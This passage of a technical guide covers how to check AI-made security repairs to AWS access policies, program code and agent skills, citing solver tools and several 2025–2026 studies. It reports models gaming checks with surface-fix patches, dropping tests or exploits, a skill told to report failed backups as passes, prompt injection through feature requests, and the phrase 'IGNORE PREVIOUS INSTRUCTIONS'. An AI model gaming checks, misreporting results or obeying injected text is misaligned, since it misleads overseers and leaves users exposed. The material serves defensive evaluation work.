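- *organisation*: limits that the company sets across its accounts
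- *denied*: everything that any of these policies explicitly denies

An unset limit removes no permissions. Exceptions to the general rules include encryption keys, which require permission in their own policy, and bucket policies that name one session of a role instead of the role itself, which can bypass the boundary and session limits. Requests between accounts follow different rules.

### Comparing policies with a solver

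A reviewer could check 1,000 requests with a short program, but real policies can match an enormous number of file names. AWS built a tool called Zelkova to compare policies without trying requests one by one. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes how it works.

Zelkova translates each policy into a logical formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows. It passes the formulas to an *SMT solver*, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that none exist. (SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories"; the theories are rules about things like text and numbers.) To test after ⊆ before, the solver looks for a request that the new policy allows and the old one refuses. If it proves that no such request exists, the repair adds no access.

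Backes and colleagues use a university course as an example. Policy X lets students read the exam, and lets teaching assistants read the exam and the answers. Policy Y lets anyone read anything in the course folder, except that students may not read the answers. In simplified form, the formulas are:

X: (student ∧ exam) ∨ (assistant ∧ (exam ∨ answers))

Y: (any file in the folder) ∧ ¬(student ∧ answers)

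The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not". The solver can prove that Y allows everything X allows. Y also lets people outside the university read the class roster and the answers, which X does not. Someone skimming Y might approve it because it explicitly keeps students away from the answers.

When Zelkova compares two policies, the first can be less permissive than the second, more permissive, or equivalent, or the two can be incomparable, meaning that each allows something the other doesn't. Zelkova can also return "unknown" if the solver runs out of time or the policy contains something the tool can't handle. Wildcards can in theory make the problem extremely hard, but Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly chosen questions within 160 milliseconds.

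If a solver finds the original and repaired policies equivalent, the repair is only a surface fix. But the solver may not find them equivalent even when the repair changes nothing that matters. The published formulas treat an action as any string of characters, so `s3:*` matches made-up actions such as `s3:Banana`, which a list of all 20 real actions doesn't match. The solver would report that the list is less permissive, although both allow the same real requests. Likewise, `s3:?*` differs from `s3:*` only because it doesn't match `s3:` with nothing after it. AWS's current tools may handle such cases better, but checking a specific harmful request is safer. Both versions allow `s3:DeleteObject` on the reports bucket, so both fail the check for forbidden requests.

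Replacing a wildcard with a full list has one small benefit, which is that the policy won't automatically include any S3 actions Amazon adds later.

### Running the checks in AWS

AWS customers can run this kind of analysis with IAM Access Analyzer, a service that runs on Zelkova, according to the conference talk *One-click Automated Reasoning in Amazon Web Services* (2020). Two of the service's checks cover all three conditions.

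| Condition | Check | What to submit |
|---|---|---|
| after ⊆ before | CheckNoNewAccess | The old policy as the "existing" one and the repaired policy as the "new" one |
| after ∩ forbidden = ∅ | CheckAccessNotGranted | The repaired policy and the forbidden actions and resources |
| needed ⊆ after | CheckNoNewAccess | The repaired policy as the "existing" one and a policy allowing only the needed requests as the "new" one |

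The last row reverses the normal use of the check. If a policy that allows exactly the needed requests adds no access to the repaired policy, the repaired policy must already allow them all.

A pass is stronger evidence than a failure. According to AWS's *CheckNoNewAccess*, a pass means the updated policy allows no new access, but a failure means only that it might. AWS's *CheckAccessNotGranted* makes the same distinction. A failure in the last row could therefore be a false alarm. The reviewer can find out by making the needed request with the application's own credentials.

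Given several actions and several resources, CheckAccessNotGranted checks whether the policy allows any of the actions on any of the resources. The 998 forbidden requests don't fit that pattern, so they need two calls. One lists the 18 unneeded actions without naming a resource, which covers all 50 buckets (900 requests). The other lists the two needed actions and the 49 buckets where they are forbidden (98 requests). Each call can list at most 100 actions and 100 resources, according to AWS's reference page *Access*. The check has no field for conditions, so it can't express "no access from outside the company network".

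A *reference policy* avoids these limits. The reviewer writes a policy that allows everything but denies the forbidden requests, then uses CheckNoNewAccess to test whether the repaired policy allows anything the reference policy doesn't. The two denials shown earlier would be enough for the toy account. They would also protect buckets the company creates later, because they cover every bucket except the one for reports. AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* recommends reference policies of this form and describes running the checks automatically on each pull request.

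Another check, CheckNoPublicAccess, tests whether a resource's policy can make it public. It doesn't need a list of forbidden requests, but it wouldn't detect that the company's own web application can delete reports. AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* describes how to run all three checks and notes that AWS charges for each new-access check.

An AWS add-on for the code editor VS Code can also run the checks on Terraform plans. Plans are a better input than source files when variables hide part of a policy. Running such checks on the plans from before and after each repair could help settle whether the nine disputed repairs in the Terraform study left access unchanged, whichever rule had flagged them.

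These checks examine only the documents that the reviewer submits, not the other policies that apply to the same role. A pass therefore applies to one policy and not necessarily to the role's effective permissions.

### Counting what a policy allows

A solver can prove that a repair made a policy less permissive, but that proof doesn't show how much access the repair removed. Even changing `0.0.0.0/0` to `0.0.0.0/1`, the trivial limit described earlier, makes a policy less permissive.

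Researchers therefore also measure *permissiveness*, the number of requests that a policy allows. They count these requests with a model counter, which calculates how many solutions a formula has without listing them all. *CloudSec* (2023) describes Quacky, an open-source tool that does this for AWS and Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Quacky can also compare two policies by counting the requests that one allows and the other doesn't. *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (2025) applied this measure to policies that a language model wrote from descriptions of the desired access.

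Two counts are more useful than the total. The *excess*, |after − needed|, is the number of allowed requests that the application doesn't need, and the *shortfall*, |needed − after|, is the number of needed requests that the policy denies. The vertical bars mean "the number of requests in". The correct repair in the example allows two requests, and its excess and shortfall are both 0. The policy for the wrong bucket also allows two requests, but both counts are 2.

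Counts can mislead a reviewer who treats them as a measure of risk. Allowing the two read actions on every bucket cuts the excess from 998 to 98, yet the application can still read the payroll bucket. A policy that allowed the two needed requests and deletion of the reports would have an excess of 1. The count also depends on how many files and actions the analyst assumes, because a wildcard matches an unlimited number of names unless the tool limits their length. Two counts are comparable only if they use the same limits. Excess is useful for ranking partial fixes and tracking a repair system over time, but it can't replace the check for forbidden requests.

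AWS has to solve a counting problem to decide whether a policy is public. According to *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024), AWS's definition of "public" assumes that a policy should name only a few trusted parties, such as accounts or networks. Network addresses complicate the count because even an ordinary office network can contain thousands of them.

### Studies of repairs by language models

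*CloudFix* (Hall, Ungaro and Eiers, 2025) is the closest study of AI repairs that uses a solver. The researchers collected 282 faulty AWS policies from posts on a public help forum. For each policy, they generated a list of requests that its repaired version should allow or deny, and checked the results with Quacky and a solver.

CloudFix also uses the solver to locate the fault. If a policy wrongly allows a request, CloudFix tests each allow statement separately to find the one responsible. If the policy wrongly denies a request, it combines each deny statement with a policy that allows everything, to see whether that statement blocks the request. If none of them does, the policy lacks a permission. The language model receives a report of the fault and gets up to five attempts at a repair. The table shows how often the repaired policy handled every listed request correctly, with and without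 the report.

| Requests listed | Without the fault report | With the fault report |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48.2% | 84.0% |
| 20 | 52.8% | 60.3% |
| 30 | 22.3% | 54.3% |
| 50 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

The decline may be due more to the model than to the method. These results come from CodeLlama-7B, a small model that was already old when the study appeared, and the study's other three models were also small. A current model would probably handle longer lists.

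Some repairs that handled 80% to 99% of the requests correctly left out explicit denials. Worse ones dropped conditions that restricted network addresses, or replaced the intended principal with one that stands for a whole AWS account. Omitting a denial or a condition can widen access, so these repairs could fail the after ⊆ before check. An accuracy score is a poor way to accept a repair, because a policy that gets nine out of ten requests right could be wrong about the one that deletes the reports.

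A perfect score doesn't show that a repair is safe, because the solver checks only the listed requests. With ten requests, the lists contained about six to allow and four to deny. In the toy account of 1,000 requests, a policy that denied only those four would pass while allowing the other 996. The models don't seem to have passed this way. In the seven complete repairs with 50 requests, CodeLlama listed the requests individually instead of using broad wildcards. But Hall and colleagues don't report what else the repaired policies allowed, though Quacky could have counted it.

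Hall and colleagues tested some requests that the model had not seen, mostly to find out whether its repairs generalised. Repairs made with the fault report handled 84.9% of these correctly, compared with 79.9% without it. The test used close variants of a listed request, such as `data2` and `data3` in place of `data1`, and the researchers want repairs to generalise to a rule for `data*`. That rule would also cover a file called `data-salaries`. Unless such a test includes a matching set of requests that the policy should refuse, a repair that grants overly broad permissions can score well.

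Hall and colleagues suggest using the solver's verdict as a reward in reinforcement learning, because it takes little compute. With 30 requests and the fault report, the solver took about one second per policy on average, while the model took more than nine minutes. A solver would be a better reward than a scanner, since rewording a policy doesn't change the solver's verdict. But if the reward covered only a short list of requests, training could produce policies that handled those requests correctly and allowed far too many others. Comparing each policy with a reference policy would cover the requests missing from the list.

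*Reparo* (2026) studied policies that language models generated from the contents of software projects. After a repair loop that used a validator's error messages, the validator accepted 99% to 100% of the policies. *Reparo* separately measured whether the policies made the right decisions on independently generated test requests. This second measure matters because a policy that allows everything can still pass the validator.

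### What policy analysis misses

An application with few permissions of its own may be able to gain more by switching to another role, which is called *role chaining*. Suppose a repair limits the web application to the two S3 requests it needs, but the application can also switch to a maintenance role that may delete any file. Someone who took over the application could then delete the reports. Comparing the old and new S3 policies would not reveal this.

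The permission `iam:PassRole` creates a similar risk. It lets a principal pass a role to an AWS service. AWS warns that a developer who can create roles could use this permission, even unintentionally, to give a privileged role to another service. An attacker with this permission who could also start a server with a privileged role and run commands on it would gain that role's permissions.

A reviewer can start with the application's role and add every role that the application can switch to or pass to a service it controls. The reviewer can repeat this for each added role until no new ones appear, then run the forbidden-request check on all of them. Permission to edit policies needs a separate check, because an application that can change its own policy can give itself any permission that the other limits allow.

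Permissions can also come from files that the repair didn't touch. AWS's *Policy evaluation for requests within a single account* explains that one allow statement is generally enough, whether it is in the role's policy or the resource's. If the policy on the reports bucket lets the application delete files, removing that permission from the application's own policy changes nothing. The bucket's statement may be in another team's project, or in no project at all if an administrator added it by hand. Reviewers should therefore collect the policies from the live account as well as the source files. Conversely, a policy that looks far too broad may be harmless if a company-wide limit already blocks the dangerous requests.

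Listing the needed requests is often the hardest part of the procedure. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) presents PrivLess, a tool that derives this list from an application's code. It finds the calls to AWS services and looks up which permissions each one requires, including extra permissions that depend on the options in the call. But a program may need permissions that don't match any call in its code. For example, the system that runs the program may write log entries on its behalf, so a tool that reads only the code could wrongly classify the permission to write logs as unnecessary. The code may also contain calls that the developer never meant to permit. PrivLess has a further step intended to correct such errors.

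Access logs are another source of evidence about which requests the application needs, but they cover only the period when logging was on. Eleven months of logs could miss a job that runs once a year, and most logs will miss the emergency procedure for restoring a backup. If an attacker has already used the application, the logs may also include the attacker's requests, which could be mistaken for ones the application needs.

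Language models might help write the list. Hall and colleagues asked GPT-5 to turn forum users' descriptions of their problems into test requests for ten policies, then checked the requests by hand. But GPT-5 also saw each corrected policy, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can work out an application's needs before anyone has corrected the policy.

Since any list may be incomplete, the company should keep the old policy available and watch for refused requests after deploying the repair, ideally until every scheduled job has run once. Someone then has to decide whether each refusal blocks a real need or is what the repair was meant to do. An AI agent that automatically allowed every refused request would gradually restore the permissions the repair removed.

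## How to check a repair to program code

A solver can often compare two access policies completely, but no method can always decide whether two versions of an ordinary program behave the same way. A reviewer therefore has to combine several checks, each of which catches some bad repairs and misses others. It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least effort, since a repair that fails one can go straight back to the model.

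### One injection flaw and three repairs

In an *injection* flaw, a program mixes text from a user into a command, which lets the user change what the command does. *From Vulnerabilities to Remediation* (Basic and Giaretta, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of flaws in code written by language models, and 17 of them reported injection flaws.

Suppose a company's web page looks up invoices by customer name. The program builds a database command in SQL, the standard language for querying databases:

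```
query = "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"
rows = db.execute(query)
```

A tester enters the name `x' OR '1'='1`. The apostrophe after the x ends the name early, and the database reads the rest as part of the command. Since '1' always equals '1', the page shows every customer's invoices.

The security property is "a search returns only invoices whose customer name equals the text entered". The search must also work for every customer, including one named O'Brien. A model might propose any of these repairs:

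```
# Filter: reject the known exploit
if "' OR '1'='1" in name: raise ValueError("Invalid name")

# Ban: reject every apostrophe
if "'" in name: raise ValueError("Invalid name")

# Separation: send the command and the name separately
rows = db.execute("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE customer = ?", (name,))
```

With separation, the question mark is a placeholder for the name. The database interprets the command before it inserts the name, so nothing in the name can become part of the command.

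The table lists the checks roughly in order of cost.

| Check | What it can rule out | Filter | Ban | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the program and run its existing tests | Damage to functions that the tests cover | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Replay the original exploit | The reported attack still works | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Try variants, such as `x' OR '2'='2` | The repair blocks only the reported input | Fail | Pass | Pass |
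| Fuzz the program with many generated inputs | Failures that nobody thought to test | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Compare its behaviour with a trusted patch | Unintended changes in behaviour | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Run a data-flow scanner | User input still reaches the command | Flagged | Flagged | Not flagged |
| Ask an expert to review the cause | The underlying mistake remains | Reject | Reject | Accept |

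### Replaying the original exploit

The reviewer should run the exploit on the old program first. If it doesn't work there, its failure on the repaired program is no evidence of a repair.

In *VulnRepairEval*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this before-and-after test to grade repairs by 12 language models. They started with about 450 published vulnerabilities in Python projects and found what looked like runnable exploit code for 109. The final benchmark contains 23 vulnerabilities. Each model received the vulnerable file with no description of the flaw and had to write a patch.

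According to the study's case-by-case results, 104 patches matched the code closely enough to apply, but 84 of them didn't stop the exploit. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with five of its 13 applied patches stopping the exploit. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and they failed mostly because they didn't find the flaw. A current model given a scanner finding with a line number should do considerably better.

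The study counts a repair as successful if the patch applies and the exploit stops working. It doesn't require the repaired code to pass functional tests, so the filter in the invoice example would count as a success. Something similar may have happened when Wang and colleagues let the models work as agents, which could explore the code and revise their patches. DeepSeek V3 went from three successes to six, the highest score in the study. The researchers attribute this partly to its tendency to add input filters, which can block an exploit without correcting the cause. They describe the failure of the original exploit as "necessary, not sufficient" evidence of a repair.

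An exploit also fails when the program no longer runs or, like the BaxBench servers, can't be reached. If a repair stops the invoice page's web server from starting, a script that checks only for leaked invoices will report the repair as successful.

Iranmanesh and colleagues avoid this mistake by recording one of three results for each exploit. *Reproduced* means the attack worked, and *blocked* means the exploit ran but the attack failed. *Inconclusive* covers timeouts, failed builds, missing test files and similar problems, and doesn't count in the repair's favor. A simpler safeguard is to send an ordinary request immediately before and after the exploit. If the page can't find an ordinary customer's invoices either, the reviewer has learned nothing about the flaw.

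### Trying variants

Even if the program still works, blocking an exploit shows only that the repair stops that particular attack. For example, an attacker can get past a filter that rejects `'1'='1` by writing `'2'='2` instead.

Iranmanesh and colleagues automated the search for such variants in their repair system, P2Patch. They tested it on 101 known vulnerabilities in Java and C/C++ projects. The system works as follows:

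1. An AI agent called the exploiter receives a description of the flaw and writes an exploit that works on the old program.
2. A second agent, the patcher, edits the program until the exploit fails.
3. The exploiter attacks the repaired program, looking for another way to exploit the same flaw.
4. If it finds one, the patcher must block that too. The exploiter then tries again, for up to four rounds.

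The controlling software, rather than either agent, runs the exploits and checks whether they worked. It undoes any change the patcher makes to the exploits, since the patcher could otherwise succeed by deleting one. It also undoes any change the exploiter makes to the program, since the exploiter could otherwise create the weakness it claims to have found.

With Claude Haiku 4.5 as both patcher and exploiter, 99 of the 101 runs produced a patch that blocked the first exploit. The exploiter then defeated 41 of those patches. With three other models, the exploiter succeeded in 31% to 47% of runs. These rates may be somewhat too high, because the software rejected exact repeats but didn't check whether a new exploit was really different.

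Iranmanesh and colleagues also needed an independent test, since the patcher had seen all of these exploits. People wrote 324 more exploits that worked on the unpatched programs and failed on the official fixes. Neither agent saw them. A single repair attempt, with no exploit to test against, blocked an average of 78.1% of them per vulnerability. P2Patch blocked 84.7%, but cost an average of $2.09 per vulnerability, compared with $0.45 for the single attempt.

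The improvement came mostly from the repeated attacks. Giving the patcher one working exploit raised the average by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and in one case it made the repair worse. In that case, a flaw in hutool, a Java library, let a malicious archive write files outside its destination folder. The patcher that saw an exploit closed the path that exploit used, and its repair blocked one of the five hidden exploits. The patcher that saw only the description made a broader repair that blocked four. A repair prompt that includes an exploit should therefore also state the security property the repair must enforce.

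P2Patch also compares results round by round, which was missing for scanner feedback. On the 98 vulnerabilities with results for every round limit, average coverage of the hidden exploits was 81.1% with no repeated attacks, 83.3% with one round and 84.8% with two. It levelled off at 85.0% after three. Security didn't decline in later rounds, perhaps because each round added a new attack instead of repeating the same check.

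Variants can also expose weaknesses in repairs by other systems. Iranmanesh and colleagues ran three published repair systems with the same model and tested the patches each system had accepted. The table covers only C/C++ vulnerabilities, and the systems worked on different subsets, so it isn't a ranking of them.

| System | Accepted patches tested | Patches that failed to block at least one hidden exploit |
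|---|---|---|
| LoopRepair | 29 | 19 |
| San2Patch | 28 | 11 |
| PatchAgent | 16 | 4 |

Some of P2Patch's own repairs were incomplete too. Of the 98 it accepted across both groups of languages, 22 failed to block at least one hidden exploit.

### Fuzzing the repaired program

*Fuzzing* runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs and checks for failures. It can find attacks that both the reviewer and the model missed, but only if they cause a visible failure. Memory errors in C and C++ are good targets because they often crash the program. An injection flaw may return the wrong invoices without crashing anything, so fuzzing can miss it.

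For the invoice page, the fuzzer could check for SQL syntax errors. With the filter in place, almost any name containing an apostrophe still causes one, because the apostrophe changes the structure of the command. With either the ban or separation, there should be none. A missing permission check is harder to fuzz for, since a page that shows private data to the wrong person looks like a page working normally.

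Meta's *Introducing AutoPatchBench* (2025) describes a benchmark of 136 C and C++ flaws that fuzzers found in real projects. Meta tested several models on 113 of the simpler ones. The models could retry until the program built and no longer crashed on the original input, and they did so for about 60% of the flaws. Ten minutes of further fuzzing and a comparison with the official patch reduced the success rate to between 5% and 11%.

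For the patches by one model, Llama 4 Maverick, Meta also asked security experts for a verdict.

| Check | Patches that passed | Patches rejected at this check |
|---|---|---|
| The program builds and the original crash is gone | 73 | |
| Ten minutes of fuzzing | 44 | 29 |
| Comparison with the official patch | 12 | 32 |
| Expert review | 5 | 7 |

Only five of the 73 patches that stopped the original crash passed every check. Meta describes some of the failures as "cheating", in which the model changed or removed code to prevent the crash without fixing its cause. The success rates are out of date because they come from 2025 models with a simple repair tool, but the order in which the patches failed is more informative. The experts rejected 39 patches that had passed fuzzing, so a clean fuzzing run is weak evidence that a patch is correct.

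### Comparing behaviour with a trusted patch

*Differential testing* runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and looks for differences. Meta used it to compare each AI patch with the developers' official patch. Its tool stops both programs at a comparable point after the patched code has run, then compares the values of their variables. It runs each input three times and ignores values that change between runs, such as random numbers.

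The tool accepted all five patches that the experts accepted, but five cases are too few to show that it rarely rejects a good patch. It also accepted seven bad ones. Some of its rules are lenient. For example, it treats two programs as equivalent if both time out. In some cases, the input that caused the original crash never reached the relevant code in the officially patched program, so the tool had nothing to compare.

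If the trusted patch in the invoice example uses separation, a search for O'Brien returns his invoices, whereas the ban rejects his name. The program's existing tests could not have caught this difference, because the original program also failed on that name when the apostrophe broke the SQL command.

*Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar problem in real projects. When developers fix a vulnerability, they often add a test for how the program should handle the input that used to trigger it. Yu and colleagues collected 209 vulnerabilities with such tests from 20 projects and ran three AI repair systems on them. More than 40% of the patches that blocked the original exploit and passed the old tests failed the developers' new tests.

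One example involves PHP's `range` function, which lists the values between two endpoints. PHP gives each type of value a number, with 6 for text. The faulty code added the type numbers of the two endpoints and assumed that a total of 12 or more meant both were text. In the call `range(9.9, '0')`, the type numbers could be 5 and 7, which also add up to 12, so PHP treated a number as text and crashed.

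The developers corrected the condition, so the call now returns ten numbers from 9.9 down to 0.9. The AI system instead added a check that raises an error unless both endpoints are text. With that check, the code no longer crashes and passes all the old tests, but a valid call still fails.

The AI patch for `range` would probably satisfy a security property such as "no arguments can make PHP read a number as text". The figure of more than 40% therefore covers all incorrect patches, not only surface fixes, because it includes secure patches that do the wrong thing. The new tests also miss some problems. Yu and colleagues compared the patches that passed with the developers' own and judged just over 70% to be equivalent. The others had problems such as poor performance.

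*PatchBench* (Vaughan, September 2026), a benchmark, reports that checking only the original exploit inflates the success rate by a factor of 1.83 on average. This implies that roughly 45% of the patches that pass the exploit check fail the fuller evaluation. It also reports that about one in four of the agents' fixes reproduces a developer's patch that the model had memorised. Such a patch may be good, but it is poor evidence that the model can repair a new flaw.

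Patches with similar text can behave differently, so a check should compare what they do. Yu and colleagues warn that one wrong variable name can make a patch useless even if it looks almost identical to the correct one. *PatchEval* (2025) measures similarity to the developers' patches but also runs security and functionality tests.

A company repairing its own code usually has no trusted patch to compare against. It can still compare the old and repaired programs on ordinary requests, where their results should normally match. For inputs that used to trigger the flaw, someone has to decide the correct result. On the invoice page, a search for `x' OR '1'='1` should return an empty list, because no customer has that name. A test that expects an empty list is stricter than one that only checks for leaked invoices. Both the ban and the filter fail the stricter test because they raise an error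 instead.

### When a model writes the test

Fuzzers and program analysers often need a *harness*, a small program that prepares the input and calls the code under test. A model can write one quickly, but if it is wrong about how the code works, the harness may contain the same error.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an Android audio driver. The driver has a list with room for 16 numbers. It reads a value from the user, rejects it if it is greater than 16, and otherwise uses it to decide how many entries to write. A model or a person who reads only these lines could easily conclude that the check makes the code safe.

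However, the value can be negative. The driver reads it as a 64-bit number and later copies it into a 32-bit variable, which keeps only the lower 32 bits. The value −(2³² − 17) passes the check because it is less than 16, but it becomes 17 when the driver copies it, so the driver writes past the end of the list.

A model asked to write a harness for this code might limit the input to values from 0 to 16, which is reasonable for normal use. An analyser would then report, correctly, that no error can occur in the harness. But the harness excludes the values an attacker would choose, so the analyser would miss the bug in the driver. Filtering by a language model had already missed this bug, as had a manual review.

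Li and colleagues built a system called EVIDENT to prevent this. It makes the harness cover the full range of every relevant number and checks that the harness follows the path in the original warning. The analyser, not the model, then determines whether the error is possible. If the harness fails a check or the analyser can't rule out the error, the warning stays open.

The test of EVIDENT used 200 warnings, of which 40 were confirmed bugs and 160 were false alarms. With GPT-5.5, EVIDENT dismissed 102 false alarms and none of the bugs. When GPT-5.5 made the final decision itself, it dismissed 11 to 18 of the 40 bugs, depending on the method. Those methods were still more accurate overall (73.0% to 76.5%, compared with 71.0% for EVIDENT) because they dismissed more false alarms. Accuracy is misleading here because it counts dismissing a real bug and keeping a false alarm as equally bad.

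EVIDENT evaluates warnings, not repairs, but the same problem could easily affect a repair. A model that adds the filter to the invoice page might also write a test that tries the known exploit and a few ordinary names. The filter would pass because the model overlooked the same variants of the exploit in both the filter and the test.

When checking a repair, unlike a warning, the reviewer has an older version known to contain the flaw. The reviewer should first run the harness on that version without supplying the exploit as an input. If the harness misses the flaw there, finding nothing in the repaired version is weak evidence that the repair worked. This test would immediately show that the 0-to-16 harness is inadequate. Passing the test wouldn't show that a harness covers every other route to the flaw, so someone other than the model that wrote the repair should also check which inputs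 the harness excludes.

### A second scanner and expert review

A second scanner is most useful if it works differently from the one that produced the finding. If a syntax rule flagged the invoice page, a model could satisfy the rule by joining the query and the name in another function. A data-flow scanner such as CodeQL should still detect that the name reaches the command. It should also flag the filter and the ban, because both leave the joined command in place.

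The scan may take less computing time than fuzzing, but sorting through the results takes a lot of a person's time. For example, the warning about the ban is arguably a false alarm, because without an apostrophe a user can't end the quoted name in this command. But the warning is still worth reading, since a later developer could remove the ban without realising that it protects the database. Wang and colleagues recommend static analysis and fuzzing before anyone accepts a model's patch, but they didn't measure how many bad patches a second scanner would catch.

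Expert review comes last because it costs the most. The expert's main task is to find the original mistake and decide whether the repair corrects it. On the invoice page, the mistake is building a command from a user's text. An expert would then search for other commands built the same way, which no test of this page would reveal. In C and C++, the mistake can be far from where the program fails. Meta notes that code that ran earlier has often corrupted the program's data, so the cause may not be in any of the functions listed in the crash report.

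Reviewers can reject many repairs that pass automated checks. In the P2Patch study, two reviewers who didn't know which model had written a patch looked for unintended changes, weakened security code, altered tests and new risks. They rejected one of 99 completed patches from Claude Haiku 4.5 and 26 of 92 from GPT-5.6-luna, although all of these had blocked the exploits and passed the regression tests available during repair.

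Expert review is not fully reliable either, since the two engineers in the study by Lunghi and colleagues disagreed in some cases. Yu and colleagues found that earlier studies relying on manual comparison didn't disclose their reviewers' criteria. Reviewers should at least record which code path convinced them that the flaw was gone.

### How complete are human patches?

Human developers also release incomplete security fixes. Wang and colleagues mention three well-known Python projects that did so. One is PyYAML, a library for reading configuration files, where an incomplete fix for a 2020 vulnerability still let attackers run code. Iranmanesh and colleagues cite earlier research on the problem, including Li and Paxson's *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (2017) and a 2025 study of incomplete security fixes in the Linux kernel.

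Their benchmark provides a baseline, because for 40 of its 101 vulnerabilities they found at least one exploit that still worked after the official fix. Of the 23 gaps whose later history they could establish with confidence, developers had closed 14, after a median of just over two years, and nine were still open in August 2026. Some of the gaps may not be dangerous, because some exploits call a library directly, and an attacker might not be able to reach the same code through a real application. The 101 vulnerabilities aren't a random sample, so 40% isn't an estimate for security patches in general.

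The benchmark allows a rough comparison between people and AI. The official fixes block 324 of its 390 exploits, but not the other 66.

| Repairs | Exploits blocked, out of 390 |
|---|---|
| Official fixes by developers | 324 (83%) |
| P2Patch with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 300 (77%) |
| One attempt by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 257 (66%) |

These totals suggest that a fairly small model with repeated attacks came close to the developers, but the comparison isn't entirely fair to either side. The researchers used the official fixes to classify the exploits, and the totals depend on how many of each type they wrote. P2Patch also gets no credit for the three vulnerabilities where it produced no accepted repair. A fair comparison would use exploits written without reference to any of the patches.

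Gaps in official fixes also limit what a comparison with a trusted patch can show. If the trusted patch fails to block an attack, a repair that behaves the same way will pass the comparison despite having the same gap. A more thorough repair may fail the comparison because it behaves differently. When a repair and a trusted patch disagree about a hostile input, the reviewer should check both against the security property before deciding which is wrong.

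## How to check a repair to an agent's instructions

AI agents take some of their instructions in ordinary English. Many can load *skills*, packages that explain how to do a particular kind of task, such as publishing a software release. *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual layout of a skill as a folder whose main file contains a name, a short description and the instructions. The main file may also list the tools the skill uses, and the folder may also contain scripts and reference documents. The agent always has each installed skill's name and description available, and it reads the rest when a task needs it. It then follows the instructions with whatever access the user has given it to files, the network and the shell.

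A skill's scripts are ordinary code, so the checks for program code apply to them. The written instructions are harder to check because the whole flaw may be one sentence. *SKILLSECURER* (Mecca, Verna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a skill that tests whether a company can restore its backups. The altered version tells the agent to change every failed result to a pass in the final report. That instruction contains no command or web address for a rule to match.

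Many flawed instructions are honest mistakes. Gandhi and colleagues scanned 1,587 skills from 75 popular GitHub repositories. Three independent analysts confirmed 53 of the 59 findings, and none of the affected skills was malicious. One affected skill instructed the agent to treat the text of a feature request as its specification and to work without pausing for approval. An attacker could steer the agent by posting a request containing text for it to read and obey, which security researchers call *prompt injection*.

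### Why rewording works on skill scanners

Strict syntax limits the ways to write a dangerous call in program code, but an English instruction has countless paraphrases, and an agent can follow nearly all of them. Scanners with fixed rules can't cover them all. Mecca and colleagues ran Cisco's Skill Scanner without its optional language model on 165 skills containing planted attacks. It detected one, and only because that attack included the phrase "IGNORE PREVIOUS INSTRUCTIONS".

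Scanners that use a language model are much better at detecting paraphrases, but they can still give a sentence the wrong severity rating. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, found that some scanners detected an attack but let it through, either because they rated it too mild to block or because a later review step dismissed it as harmless. A repair that only softens the wording could plausibly get a flaw past a scanner in the same way.

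Some repairs can clear a finding without limiting what the skill can do. Skill Scanner reports skills that don't declare which tools they use, and adding the declaration should clear the finding. But Gandhi and colleagues assume that this declaration doesn't restrict the skill. The permission settings of the *host*, the program that runs the agent, determine what the agent can do.

Scanners may also flag a sentence that makes a skill safer. In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, Sanko and Tian (2026) studied lines that reduce a person's control over an agent, such as an instruction to publish changes without asking. They estimate that about one in seventeen English-language skills on GitHub contains such a line. The rule against excessive autonomy in NVIDIA's scanner SkillSpector flagged "never overwrite silently" as well as instructions to do the opposite. Clearing such a finding could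 mean deleting a safeguard, as with the policy statement that denied `s3:*`.

Sanko and Tian also tested whether a more specific question would help. They ran both scanners, with GPT-5.4 as the language model, on 400 passages, 61 of which reduced human control. They then gave GPT-5.4 their own definitions and asked it directly whether each passage loosened or tightened control.

| Method | Alarms that were correct (precision) | Loosening passages found (recall) | F1 |
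|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 20% | 82% | 0.33 |
| Skill Scanner with GPT-5.4 | 39% | 15% | 0.21 |
| SkillSpector with GPT-5.4 | 27% | 46% | 0.34 |
| Either of the two scanners | 28% | 51% | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.4 with the specific question | 71% | 61% | 0.65 |

F1 combines precision and recall, and a low value in either one pulls it down. The comparison gives the specific question an advantage, because the correct answers came from the same definitions that GPT-5.4 received, while the scanners were looking for attacks and vulnerabilities. The result suggests that a model judging a repair should be given the security property, not just asked whether the skill looks dangerous, though it doesn't show that the specific question would find more attacks. Even with that question, GPT-5.4 missed about four in ten of the loosening passages, so such a judge needs to be validated too.

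### How patches fared in live runs

Mecca and colleagues built SkillSecurer, which finds weaknesses in skills and writes patches for them. They tested its detection on 345 altered skills, with a record of each change. The record matters because a scanner can flag a skill for something unrelated to the planted attack. With Claude Sonnet 5 as its language model, Skill Scanner flagged all 165 skills in one part of the test but pointed to the planted change in only about 79% of them. In the rest, a repair could clear every reported finding and leave the attack in place. SkillSecurer, using the same model, identified the planted change in all 345 skills.

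Mecca and colleagues then scanned 954 popular skills from the public catalogue skills.sh, and SkillSecurer flagged 168 of them (17.6%). Reviewers examined 100 of its 289 findings and confirmed 84, so the share of skills with a real weakness may differ somewhat from 17.6%. SkillSecurer produced complete patches for 75 of the confirmed findings. The reviewers read these patches and judged 65 effective. The other ten typically left part of the risk in place, relied on instructions that nothing enforced, or restricted the skill too much.

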